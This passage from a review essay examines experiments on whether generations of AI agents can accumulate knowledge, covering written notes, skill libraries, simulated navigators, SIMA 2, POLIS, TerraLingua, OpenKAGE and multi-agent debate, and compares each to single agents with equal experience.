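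The students' other abilities declined little, if at all. They scored 65.7 percent on a test of general knowledge, where the original model scored 68.4, and 73.2 percent on mathematics problems, where it scored 70.4. But each student had trained on only 64 to 245 short recordings, so the results do not show how much would be lost with longer training.

An agent that watches several predecessors has to combine routes that may conflict. In Mesoudi's simulations, people were most successful when they copied each step from whoever did it best, but an agent can do this only if it can judge the steps separately.

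### Passing on written notes

Written notes can contain reasons as well as actions, and any agent that reads the language can use them. Liu's worlds measure how much of what an agent learns is preserved when it is written down. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The agent has to discover by trial and error that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, that one button starts a timed operation, and that the other button completes it if the dials are set correctly and the agent has already made one other move.

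The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 0.6 percent of its lives without help and in 95.8 percent with a note written by the world's designer. A short note can therefore hold the rules, and the reader can follow them, so if a chain of agents fails, it must be for another reason.

Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain read a 300-character note from its predecessor, played one life and wrote a note for its successor. The score was the number of stages completed in a life, from zero to five. All six language models did worse in the chain. Experience raised the long-lived agent's score above that of an agent that started without help, and the chain missed between 19 and 48 percent of that gain.

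Two further versions of the chain show where the losses arise. These are the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four lives, in the ten worlds where it lost most:

| How experience passed on | Score |
|---|---|
| Each agent writes a note from the last note and its own life | 1.65 |
| The writer can also read records of all earlier lives, but the note is no longer | 3.47 |
| Each new agent reads all earlier records and gets no note | 4.29 |
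| One agent lives all eight lives | 4.24 |

In these worlds, a new agent given the full record did as well as the agent whose experience it recorded, so replacing the agent did no harm. Shortening the record to 300 characters reduced the score by about 0.8, and repeatedly summarizing earlier summaries reduced it by a further 1.8.

Liu attributes the losses to rules that become clear only after several lives. An agent that has seen a lamp blink once doesn't know that this matters, so it leaves it out of what it passes on. The next agent may see another clue but cannot compare the two. The losses almost disappeared in worlds that a model could solve within two lives, which fits this explanation. More capable models still lost knowledge, but in harder worlds.

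Notes preserved conclusions better than they led to new ones. When GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly in one note, it also did so in the next 89 percent of the time. A missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time. At these rates, gains and losses would balance when a chain had about 56 percent of the rules. The notes levelled off at about half, although scores were still rising in the eighth life. The growth equation produces the same kind of ceiling when each generation loses a fixed share of its knowledge.

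In the ten hardest-hit worlds, raising the limit on notes to 1,500 characters increased the chain's score from 1.65 to 3.83, but doubling the limit again brought no further gain. Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. Since storage is cheap, it is better to keep the full record and write every summary from it.

The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses would be as large in real work. In an earlier study of video games, chains of people learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, but each successor played the same game and could reuse a route.

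### Skill libraries and finding the right record

Agents can also leave behind skills, which are folders of instructions that may include working code. Code is the most reliable written form, because a successor can run it without understanding it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and software. Skills that people had written and vetted raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent.

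Skills that agents wrote themselves had the opposite effect, reducing success by 8 to 11.5 percentage points in three set-ups compared with having no skills. Some agents never opened the skill files, some used effort on writing them that was needed for the task, and some followed confident but wrong advice. However, the agents had to write the skills before attempting the task, so they had no experience of it to record.

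*Skill∞* (2026) reports a method that improves machine-written skills through repeated rounds of testing and rewriting. Agents with these skills passed 60.7 percent of tests, compared with 56.4 percent for human-written skills, 45.5 percent for no skills, and 42.9 percent for skills that agents wrote without this process. Passing on knowledge in writing seems to depend heavily on a verifier that can reject bad advice before it spreads.

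A growing library also makes the right skill harder to find. By one count, a public collection grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in under three weeks in early 2026. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave agents the skills they needed and then added irrelevant ones. With 1,000 of these added, the share of the right skills that agents opened fell from 73.6 to 27.4 percent, and in about half of all runs they opened none. Success within three attempts fell less, from 51.6 to 38.6 percent, because capable agents could sometimes succeed without the skills.

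When the agents only had to choose skills from the same library, they still picked out 73.9 percent of the right ones. Choosing a handful of skills before starting work brought the success rate back to 51.6 percent and cut the amount of text the agents processed by nearly three quarters.

Studies differ on how large a library can get before search begins to fail. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that performance dropped when a library grew from one skill to ten, but changed little from ten to 30. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which agents selected skills well from libraries of up to 64 but much less well at 256, unless they had a better way of narrowing the choice. So a library can keep growing while the agents that use it become less capable.

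### What happens to the brakes on human culture

Software agents can avoid copying errors by inheriting exact copies of files. Human groups need enough learners to preserve a difficult skill, but a backup can preserve a network or program even if no agent is using it. A small population of agents can therefore keep what earlier agents learned, although it may still have too little variety to discover much.

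Developers can train one network and then copy it, which greatly reduces the training needed per agent. Every person has to spend part of a lifetime acquiring inherited knowledge, as in Mesoudi's model, while a thousand agents can share the results of one training run. Developers have to train again when they change the network's design, because the old weights no longer fit. If they keep all earlier data to avoid model collapse, the amount of training data also grows. If each generation adds an equal amount, the tenth trains on ten times as much data as the first.

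Agents that learn from records are limited by working memory instead of Mesoudi's lifetime budget. If an agent has room for 100 notes alongside its task, an archive of a million notes helps only as far as the agent finds the right 100, and it has to find and read them again for the next task. A shared memory, like the one in the agent society POLIS, gives agents access to each other's notes but does not enlarge their working memory. Better search and shorter notes make better use of the limited room, though summaries may leave out clues that nobody yet understands. Developers can free up room by training the notes into the agent's weights, but training costs money and risks erasing older skills.

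## Experiments with generations of agents in virtual worlds

Agents can inherit knowledge through any of these channels without improving on it. An experiment that tests the growth argument therefore has to run several generations and check that later ones do better. It also has to compare the whole chain of generations with one long-lived agent that gets the same total amount of practice, because practice alone might explain the improvement. The source of the success signal also matters, because agents that improve only through grades from a designer or another model can't improve beyond what that grader can judge.

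Researchers have run such experiments with very simple agents, small neural networks and an agent built on a large AI model. In several, having multiple generations helped the agents, but none has produced exponential growth in capabilities.

### Navigators that follow each other

The simplest of these agents imitate homing pigeons. A pigeon that repeatedly flies home from the same place settles into its own route, which is rarely the shortest. When researchers kept replacing the more experienced bird in a pair with a newcomer, the routes became more direct. *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory* (Dalmaijer, 2022) reproduced this effect with agents that could not teach, communicate or judge how well they had done.

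At each step, an agent chooses its heading by combining four directions, each with some random error: towards the goal, towards its companion, towards the next landmark on its remembered route, and straight on. In *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, Dalmaijer (2024) revised the model and compared three ways of making 60 journeys. In the first, one agent made every journey, and in the second, a fixed pair did. In the third, which had five generations, a newcomer joined after every 12 journeys and, once there were two agents, replaced the more experienced one.

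Dalmaijer measured efficiency as the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled, so a perfect route scores 1. With the settings that produced the largest effect, efficiency rose by 0.091 per generation, while the lone agent and the fixed pair hardly improved. Newcomers helped because they had no remembered route to follow, which made them more likely than experienced agents to stray from a detour towards the goal. Since the two agents stayed close together, the newcomer pulled both onto a slightly straighter path, which it remembered and later passed on.

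The advantage of generations was much smaller when each arrangement used its best settings. With generations, final routes were then about 13 percent longer than a straight line, compared with 14 percent for fixed pairs and 16 percent for lone agents. The large gains came from settings in which agents relied heavily on memory, so those without newcomers stayed on poor routes.

Dalmaijer also replaced parts of the model with random noise. Without the pull towards a companion, or without memory, the gain fell below 0.001 per generation. When agents after the first generation had no sense of the goal, it fell to 0.008. In the 2022 version, the gains had continued without that sense, so the effect of removing it depended on details of the model.

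These agents got no feedback on their performance, but the designer gave them a compass that pointed roughly towards the answer. Efficiency in the task cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.091 per generation could continue for 11 generations at most. In 2024, Dalmaijer stopped calling the result cumulative culture, partly because the agents only became more efficient at one task and never developed new behaviour.

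### DeepMind's early experiments

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how DeepMind trained generations of neural networks in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates the terrain and the games. Agents learned from the games' rewards, and the training system kept changing the tasks in response to their behaviour. Each new generation also learned by distillation from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the test tasks, and people could not have done those either.

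Each generation of agents in DeepMind (2021) built on the one before, but the experiment can't show how fast capability grew, because each generation also redefined the measure of progress. Suppose a score is a percentage of the best result that any agent has achieved so far. If a new generation doubles the best result, an older agent that has not changed drops from 100 to 50. Scores from different generations then have no common unit. Changing the measure is useful in training because it leaves agents something to improve. DeepMind called the process potentially open-ended, limited only by what the worlds could contain and what the networks could represent.

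DeepMind's later experiment with coloured spheres had no chain of generations, only a single step from a scripted expert to a learner. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, measured how much the learner gained from the expert with this formula:

transmission = ½ × (F − S)/E + ½ × (H − S)/E

E is the expert's score, S is the learner's score alone, F is the learner's score when the expert stays throughout, and H is the learner's score when the expert leaves halfway. If the expert earns 20 points, a learner that follows perfectly but remembers nothing might earn 20 when the expert stays, 10 when it leaves halfway, and none alone, which gives a transmission score of 0.75. A learner that remembers the route earns 20 points whether the expert stays or leaves halfway, so its transmission score is 1.

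During training in a simple version of the world, the learner first explored, then followed the expert, then remembered the route after the expert had gone. Finally, it learned to find the right order of spheres by experiment. Its transmission score then fell towards zero while its performance kept rising, because it no longer needed the expert. It did slightly better than the expert, which was scripted to pass through the centre of every sphere although touching the edge was enough.

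Agents that trained without an expert never got that far. With five spheres, a random order is right only one time in 12, and agents lose a point for every wrong sphere, so these agents learned to avoid the spheres. The demonstrations therefore helped the learner pick up a general method of solving the task as well as particular routes. But the expert's knowledge came from its programmers, not from earlier agents, and the learner's improvement on it was a small shortcut.

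*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulates agents that search for rewards, either alone or while observing an expert, in a world whose layout can change. It reports that an observer can acquire a model of the environment without inferring what the expert knows or wants. If so, demonstrations may help with new layouts even when the learner cannot see the reasons for each action. This study also concerns what passes from an expert to an observer, not what a chain of observers could build up.

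### Generations against one long life

Cook and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a chain of learning agents can do better than one agent with equal experience. They count accumulation as successful only if

R(last generation, after T steps of its own) > R(single learner, after G × T steps)

where R is the score in test environments, T is the length of one generation's life and G is the number of generations. With five generations of 100,000 steps, the last generation has to beat a single learner that has had 500,000.

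The inequality counts the steps of only one agent per generation, although generations in the experiments had three to eight members. In the standard procedure, the next generation sees only the member that scored highest at the end of its life. Choosing the best of several attempts can raise scores even without inheritance, and the inequality doesn't require giving the single learner the same number of attempts. In Memory Sequence, one of the three tasks, agents could instead see the whole previous generation, and in the in-weights version they had to learn whom to follow.

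For in-context accumulation, a life is one episode, in which an agent makes several attempts at the same task. The agent's weights stay fixed, and only its working memory changes. Agents first train for a long time alongside an "oracle", a program with full information about the task. They see the oracle all the time in the first attempt, less in each later one, and never in the last (100, 67, 33 and 0 percent of the time with four attempts), so they learn to remember what they have seen and to act alone. During testing, earlier agents take the oracle's place.

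In the in-weights form of accumulation, an agent's life is a whole training run. Each generation starts with random weights in a world where it can see its predecessors, which fade from view as training goes on. The agents get no reward for imitation, so they learn to imitate only if it brings them more reward from the task.

Cook and colleagues used three tasks and averaged their results over ten runs with different random seeds:

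- In Memory Sequence, an agent has to guess a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits, gaining a point for each right digit and losing one for each wrong digit.
- In Goal Sequence, it has to visit three types of goal in a hidden order on a 7-by-7 grid, while seeing only the nine cells directly in front of it.
- In the travelling-salesperson task, it has to visit every city by the shortest route it can find without being able to see where all the cities are.

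With in-context accumulation, later generations beat single learners on all three tasks. On Memory Sequence, they also beat the deliberately imperfect oracles they had trained with. The comparison with single learners was not entirely even, because those learners had trained without an oracle. On the travelling-salesperson task, single learners trained for long lives made little progress, so Cook and colleagues could compare the generations only with learners trained for short lives.

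In-weights accumulation gave the most striking results. On Memory Sequence, one generation of accumulation beat a single learner trained for the length of five generations. On Goal Sequence, the generations beat an agent trained continuously for the length of four accumulation steps. On the travelling-salesperson task, the generations took two rounds to overtake a learner with five generations' worth of training, but improved much less after that.

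The gap on Memory Sequence is due partly to inheritance and partly to a weakness of the single learner. Cook and colleagues attribute the weakness to primacy bias, in which a network learns too much from its early experience and then stops improving. A new generation starts with fresh weights but can still follow its predecessors. To test how much a fresh start helps, they reset the last two layers of some networks to random values. Resets helped single learners, but combining generations with resets worked better than either method alone.

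So starting again explains part of the benefit of generations, and inheritance adds to it. Similarly, the navigators improved because their newcomers had no bad routes to unlearn. This is good evidence that later generations can add something, as premise 2 requires. It is much weaker evidence for compounding, because escaping old habits gives no reason to expect each generation to add more than the last.

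### Demonstrators that were too accurate

Cook and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the oracles during training on Memory Sequence. They made an oracle less accurate by corrupting its information about the task, so that it consistently pursued the wrong answer instead of acting at random.

Agents trained with very accurate oracles later accumulated less. Cook and colleagues think these agents learned to depend on copying and did not learn enough about finding things out for themselves. If the oracles were too unreliable, the agents never learned to make good use of others. Oracles between these extremes produced the best results.

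In ordinary imitation learning, better demonstrations produce better imitators, because the learner only has to match the demonstrator. Agents that accumulate knowledge have to surpass the demonstrator, so they also need practice at noticing its mistakes.

How much error is useful depends on the task. Goal Sequence needed oracles that were more accurate but still imperfect, probably because an agent first has to find another agent and keep up with it. Even the successful agents usually did slightly worse in their last attempt or two, when they could see little or nothing of their predecessor. They had learned most of the route but still relied too much on the demonstration.

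These results complicate the idea that digital agents will progress faster because they copy so well. The oracles' accuracy affected how agents learned to learn, before any generations began. The experiment does not show what would happen if the predecessors in a long chain became almost perfect, but agents could develop the same dependence on copying if they continued to train.

### SIMA 2 and a model as judge

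Software can calculate the reward in the tasks that Cook and colleagues used, but commercial video games rarely provide a score for an instruction such as "gather the berries". *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that gets this score from another AI model.

SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that has trained on gameplay. It sees the screen and controls a game with a keyboard and mouse. To improve in a new game, it repeats four steps:

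1. A Gemini model looks at the situation and sets a task.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts.

The SIMA Team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. In one test they kept the list of tasks fixed, to see if the agent would improve without easier tasks. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

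However, the Gemini judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores. An agent that trains on a judge's scores may partly learn to do what that judge scores highly. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A second test in ASKA gives better evidence that the agent gained useful skills. This time Gemini also chose the tasks, and it concentrated on the agent's weaknesses, such as the unfamiliar crafting menu. Afterwards, people gave the agent instructions and recorded how far it got in the game. It built a shelter within an hour and progressed much further than the original SIMA 2.

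The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, where its scores rose on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more. It then did better than the original agent on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. These were mainly navigation tasks, such as finding a red mushroom. The result shows some transfer between simulated worlds, but the experiment didn't test transfer to the physical world.

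Initial gameplay training lowered SIMA 2's scores, compared with the original Gemini model, by about 15 percent on competition mathematics, almost 20 percent on graduate-level science questions, and 8 percent on coding. These are percentages of the original scores, not percentage points. The training was still necessary, because the same type of Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2 percent of game tasks without it. These losses came before the self-improvement rounds, so they don't show whether those rounds caused further forgetting.

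If each round of training counts as a generation, SIMA 2 is an example of agents learning from records of their predecessors. But the SIMA Team did not compare successive generations with one continuous learner, and in practice the process resembles a single agent that keeps training. It also depends on outside knowledge, because Gemini, which judges the agent's attempts, already has extensive knowledge of games and can recognise a campfire or a shelter. If the agent discovered something valuable that Gemini could not recognise, it would get no credit and would be less likely to keep the discovery. The team hopes such agents could go on inventing and learning tasks forever, which would require Gemini to be able to judge each new task.

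### Agents that inherit genes instead of lessons

Some simulations have no judge, and agents survive and reproduce or die. Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built one, *JaxLife*, to study whether agents could evolve cumulative culture and technology. An agent with enough energy can produce a child, which inherits the parent's weights with small random changes. An agent's weights stay fixed during its life, and its memory of recent events is lost when it dies.

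In principle, the agents can also leave knowledge behind by sending messages, reshaping the land and programming robots. Lu and colleagues proved that a large enough world of robots could carry out any computation, and they designed useful robots by hand to show what was possible.

The agents in JaxLife did much less than this. In one run, agents and robots formed a diagonal strip of productive land and travelled along it. Energy use rose sharply, then fell after the strip collapsed. With 256 agents, the simulation went through larger booms and busts as the population exhausted its main source of food. Land in JaxLife gradually returns to its natural state, so improvements also disappear unless agents maintain them. Lasting records seem to matter for language-model agents too. In *TerraLingua*, societies that could pass on culture only through messages accumulated little of it.

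Lu and colleagues suggest that near-extinctions might encourage agents to store information for later generations. Their results show that a world can allow complex technology without its inhabitants developing much of it.

In the Harvard project on evolving agents, the agents did not learn during their lives. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of over 60,000 agents for up to two million steps. Each agent had a small network without memory.

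In one of their worlds, agents lived in the sea and sometimes wandered onto a beach, where many died of thirst. Their bodies left food on land that the survivors could not reach, so the population shrank. Some populations then evolved agents that walked inland, ate and returned to the water. In the largest version of the world, this behavior evolved in all four runs when agents had a compass, but in only one of four when they didn't. Populations in small worlds were more likely to die out. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, told the Kempner Institute that an early accident is less likely to wipe out a larger population, which also has more time to recover.

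Progress came in a single jump. In a typical run with a compass, agents began to collect the inland food after about 150,000 steps and had cleared the beach by 200,000. Population size then remained largely stable for the other 1.8 million steps, as the agents had already evolved a solution to this world's problem.

Cultural inheritance should spread skills faster than genetic inheritance, but neither evolutionary simulation measures the difference, because neither includes a matching population that learns from its elders.

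*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) comes closer to combining survival with culture. Its agents learn during their lives and can change their environment by watering plants and spreading seeds. They receive no instruction in farming, which develops only if individual agents value future rewards enough to do work that benefits them later. Social learning then stabilises farming and allows the population to keep growing.

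The study describes a tipping point between foraging and farming. This change is a single jump, like the arrival of writing. It would lead to exponential growth only if farming also made further discoveries easier, and each of those made the next ones easier too.

### The shape of the curves

The experiments that used a fixed measure of progress, or none beyond survival, differ in what they can show about growth:

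| Experiment | Source of the success signal | Equal-experience comparison | Generations | Shape of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmaijer's navigators | None, but a built-in sense of the goal | Yes | 5 | Rises towards a fixed maximum |
| Cook and colleagues, in-weights | Reward from the task | Yes, along one line of agents | About 5 | Early gains, then a near-stop on one task |
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | A Gemini model | No | Several rounds of training | Rises until the agent passes every task |
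| JaxLife | Survival | No | Many, overlapping | Booms and collapses |
| Harvard's evolving agents | Survival | No | Many, overlapping | One step, then a plateau |

None of these curves is exponential, and most could not have been because their measures have a maximum. Route efficiency cannot exceed 1, the hidden sequences have at most 24 digits, and Gemini's scores cannot exceed 100. Goal Sequence has no fixed end, but each attempt lasts only 30 or 50 moves, which limits how many goals an agent can reach.

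Chains of about five generations are also too short to distinguish linear from exponential growth, because the two curves are still so close that random differences between runs could easily hide the gap.

Longer chains of generations need little computation in small worlds. The Memory Sequence and travelling-salesperson experiments each ran in under 20 minutes on one graphics processor. But running more generations on the same tasks would not help much. The digits in Memory Sequence are random, so knowing the first ten doesn't make the eleventh any easier to guess. Even with an endless sequence, each new digit would take as many guesses as the last, so growth would be linear at best, however well the agents learned.

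Researchers could also learn more by varying how much knowledge each generation loses. *Time Without Death* (2026), which describes studies like that of Cook and colleagues as closest to its own work, makes this loss the independent variable and measures capability separately from culture. That would help separate the effects of forgetting and discovery in the growth equation.

Testing premise 3 requires a world in which early discoveries make later ones easier, and a measure that stays the same as agents improve. The game ASKA meets part of this requirement, because players have to gather materials and make tools before they can build. The SIMA Team compared how far three agents got in ASKA: SIMA 1, SIMA 2 and the version of SIMA 2 that had trained on its own experience. The comparison shows a large improvement, but it doesn't establish a growth curve, because it covers only three agents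 and they differ in design as well as experience.

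## Experiments with societies of language models

In the experiments described so far, agents learned mainly by watching their predecessors or training on what they did. Researchers have also tested whether written knowledge accumulates in groups of language models. Most report gains, but the gains often shrink or disappear when the group is compared with a single agent given the same amount of computation.

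### Chains of people

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) provide a human baseline. They organized 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and then left a message for the next player. In one game, players had to find a key to use a door while avoiding monsters. The message box already contained the previous player's text, which people could edit, delete or leave alone. They earned a bonus for their own results and for their successor's.

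The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. Messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Early players mostly added warnings, goals and facts about how objects behaved, while later ones added fewer facts and somewhat more general strategy. People who played well edited the message most, and those who failed early often left it unchanged, so a chain could recover quickly from one bad player.

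Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from another study, who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the chains got about as far as the lone players, after about the same total number of lives. The comparison is imperfect because lone players resumed at the level where they had died, while each new member of a chain started the game again. The result is still good evidence for premise 1, since a few sentences preserved most of what mattered. It does not show that generations have any advantage over one long life, which the growth argument also depends on.

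### POLIS: small models that check each other's work

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a society called POLIS from four language models with 1 to 4 billion weights each. A generation here is one cycle of the following steps:

1. A generator writes new mathematics problems. If the models solve more than a target share of them, the next problems are harder.
2. Each model solves the problems on its own.
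3. Every other model checks each solution, and a single rejection is enough to discard it.
4. The models rank the remaining solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best enter a shared memory.
5. Once 1,024 verified solutions have accumulated, every model trains on them.

Zhuang tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. Their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. Removing one part of the system at a time showed which parts mattered most:

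| Version of POLIS | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 54.8% |
| No shared memory | 49.6% |
| No ranking by quality | 47.8% |
| No weight updates | 45.5% |
| No checking by peers | 37.8% |

The four models averaged about 41.5 percent before they joined POLIS, so without peer checking they ended up worse than they started. This strongly supports the part of premise 4 that requires a verifier, although here the verifier was just the other models.

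It is less clear how much the society learned that its members didn't already know. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of five attempts. If its peers pick out the successful attempt and the model trains on it, the model may then succeed in four of five attempts without learning any new method.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. Zhuang also tried several methods that train one model by itself, and the best of them achieved about two thirds of POLIS's average gain. The strongest of the four models gained the least, as one would expect if the others were partly catching up. Because one rejection was enough to discard a solution, an idea that only one model could follow would never have reached the shared memory. A better test of discovery would start with problems that none of the original models can solve in a thousand attempts, and count how many the society learns to solve.

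### Notes that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* starts with twenty agents on a grid where food is scarce, so they have to survive as well as learn. All twenty run on the same 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Each lives for at most 100 steps and can produce offspring, which inherit its personality settings with small changes but none of its memories. Agents can leave notes on the grid that others can read, edit or destroy.

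The researchers ran each version of this world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, or about 17 full lifetimes. One line of notes began with records of first meetings and offers to cooperate. Later agents turned these into project ideas, and then into a detailed plan for sharing energy that drew on other agents' maps of food. The longest line in a run averaged 175 links, compared with 51 when agents could write notes but not see them.

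The second figure casts some doubt on the first. A Claude model judged which notes descended from which, and it found lines of 51 notes even among agents that could not read any notes. Spoken messages and the agents' own memories may have carried some ideas forward, but the model may also have mistaken similar notes for related ones. It also rated most notes as having no novelty, and fewer than one in 200 as having medium or high novelty.

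Survival is a more objective measure, and the notes didn't improve it. Populations that could not see notes lasted longest, at 2,251 steps on average, perhaps because they had less to think about. Readable notes did lead to more collective memory and division of labour. Agents asked to be creative wrote more notes, almost ten each, but they neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average. So the agents in *TerraLingua* accumulated a written culture, but there is little evidence that it made them more capable.

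### Shared skills in Minecraft

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures capability more directly, by how far agents progress in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to make better tools. Three agents play for 30 game days, each in its own copy of the same world. Every dawn, each agent sorts what it has learned. It keeps facts such as where it left a chest in a private memory, and puts what might help others in a second store: general advice, with the conditions under which it applies, and short programs for particular tasks. Every two days, a model merges the group's advice, combining duplicates and resolving contradictions. Programs spread unchanged, and only the agent that wrote a program can revise it.

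With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model, six of 30 agents obtained obsidian, a material that takes many steps to make. Four of them used it to enter the Nether, a separate and more advanced region. No agents without knowledge stores obtained obsidian or entered the Nether. Those agents died an average of 27.9 times each, compared with 16.2 times for agents with the full system.

Sharing accounts for only part of this difference. When agents kept their own stores but could not share them, two still obtained obsidian and one entered the Nether, with an average of 17.4 deaths each. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs per version are too few to separate the contributions of the components. Groups that shared advice word for word, without merging it, never obtained obsidian, even though two of their agents had the complete procedure available.

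The underlying model also contributed a lot. Of the 30 agents without any stores, 16 made diamond tools, presumably helped by text about Minecraft in the model's training data.

In the experiment's one real change of generation, Yuan and colleagues gave a group's accumulated stores to nine new agents that ran on a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash. These agents died 19.7 times each on average, compared with 25.7 for nine that started with nothing, and seven of them found diamonds instead of three. Knowledge can thus pass between models whose weights are incompatible. But the new group did not pass its own stores on to a third, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would grow over further generations.

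### Agents that rewrite their own tools

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier, longer experiment in which agents shared experience. Each agent is a language model plus code that determines its tools and how it works through a task. The agents rewrite this code but don't change the model. In each of 30 rounds, two parent agents pool their past code changes, failed attempts and test results, and each uses the pool to produce an improved child. This process is closer to recursive self-improvement than to teaching.

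The control was an earlier method in which agents evolve in separate branches. Weng and colleagues ran it for twice as many rounds, so that both methods produced the same number of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best agent from the sharing group solved 71.0 percent of the tasks, and the best from the separate branches solved 56.7 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 percent.

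The histories of individual tools explain much of the gap. Agents in the separate branches together discovered all nine of the most useful tools, but four of these stayed in branches that did not lead to the best agent. The sharing group's best agent had eight. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that combining discoveries from several predecessors helps.

The sharing group's overall improvement on SWE-bench Verified, from a starting score of 20.0 percent, is harder to interpret. Weng and colleagues switched both methods from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. The switch may explain much of the improvement, but it cannot explain the gap between the methods, since both switched models.

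### Groups against one agent with the same budget

Five agents discussing a question for two rounds call a model about ten times, while a single agent answering once calls it only once, so the group may do better just because of the extra calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked for this in nine published studies. Groups had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers and combine them, for example by majority vote. Across the studies, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models with repeated attempts or a matched budget.

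In one of those studies, the benefit came from collecting several answers, and the debate that followed undid some of it. A single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time. A vote among five agents' answers before they debated would have been right 74.7 percent of the time, but after the debate the agents were right 71.5 percent of the time.

A simple model shows how talking can make a group worse. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer, c the chance that a wrong agent corrects itself during a round, and w the chance that a right agent gives up its answer. One round of discussion changes p by

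(1 − p)·c − p·w

If c is 30 percent and w is 10 percent, the two effects balance when 75 percent of the agents are right. A group that starts at 60 percent improves to 66 percent after one round, but a group that starts at 90 percent falls to 84 percent. More rounds bring both groups closer to 75 percent. Liu's chains of agents that passed on short notes had a similar ceiling, because they lost correct rules as well as finding new ones.

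Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that discussion cannot add information about the answer if all the agents have seen the same evidence, although it may help them use the evidence better. Groups should therefore have more to gain from discussion when their members know different things.

An experiment in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer et al., 2026) fits this prediction. Five copies of a model had to work out the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could test only eight inputs per function. The copies could use a message board, but nobody told them to cooperate or that their functions were the same. Scores were on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average earns 0.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.63 without the board and 0.94 with it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about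 0.1 each.

The other ten models gained little or nothing. Three Claude models never posted, and a fourth, Fable 5.1, mostly posted its results after finishing, too late to help the others much. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their queries while it found out which inputs mattered, and they then divided up the remaining tests.

Five agents with eight tests each have 40 in total, so much of the gain may come from pooling data. Sol and Astra gained little when each agent could run 32 tests. Eichhorn and colleagues did not compare the group with a single agent that had all 40. Nothing carried over from one run to the next.

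Theorists still disagree about whether groups of agents outperform single agents. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat groups when both could produce the same amount of reasoning. But they expect groups to become competitive when an agent can no longer use all of its working memory well. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes work that favors groups, including a proof that their relative advantage grows with the number of steps in a task. In another example, a system completed a million steps without an error by giving each step to a separate model call. Building up knowledge over many generations is a long task, so tests on short questions may underestimate what groups can do.

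### Convergence on a few ideas

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) came closest to an equal-experience comparison for language models. Ten agents played for 100 rounds, repeatedly choosing among 25 options with different average payoffs. In some populations, agents could look at what another agent had just chosen and earned. These agents had a single text budget for deciding both whom to observe and which option to choose.

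A simple hand-written algorithm earned more when it could observe others, so the information was useful. But none of the three language models clearly benefited on an equal budget, and all earned 30 to 52 percent less per unit of text. One, Qwen3-14B, ran out of budget or otherwise failed to make a valid choice in 19 percent of rounds, compared with 2 percent when its agents worked alone.

The agents copied good options. For GPT-OSS-20B, a copied option was better than anything the agent had found by itself in 93 percent of the cases that Jha and colleagues could compare. The problem was that all the agents copied the same options and stopped trying others.

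Jha and colleagues then let agents write and revise skill files, so that one agent could improve on another's discovery. By the end, most agents' skills descended from only one or two of the population's first revisions, so the agents were building on each other's work, as premise 3 requires. One model found useful skills sooner, and another spent a third less on learning, but neither clearly beat independent learners at the same cost.

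### Drift and shared mistakes

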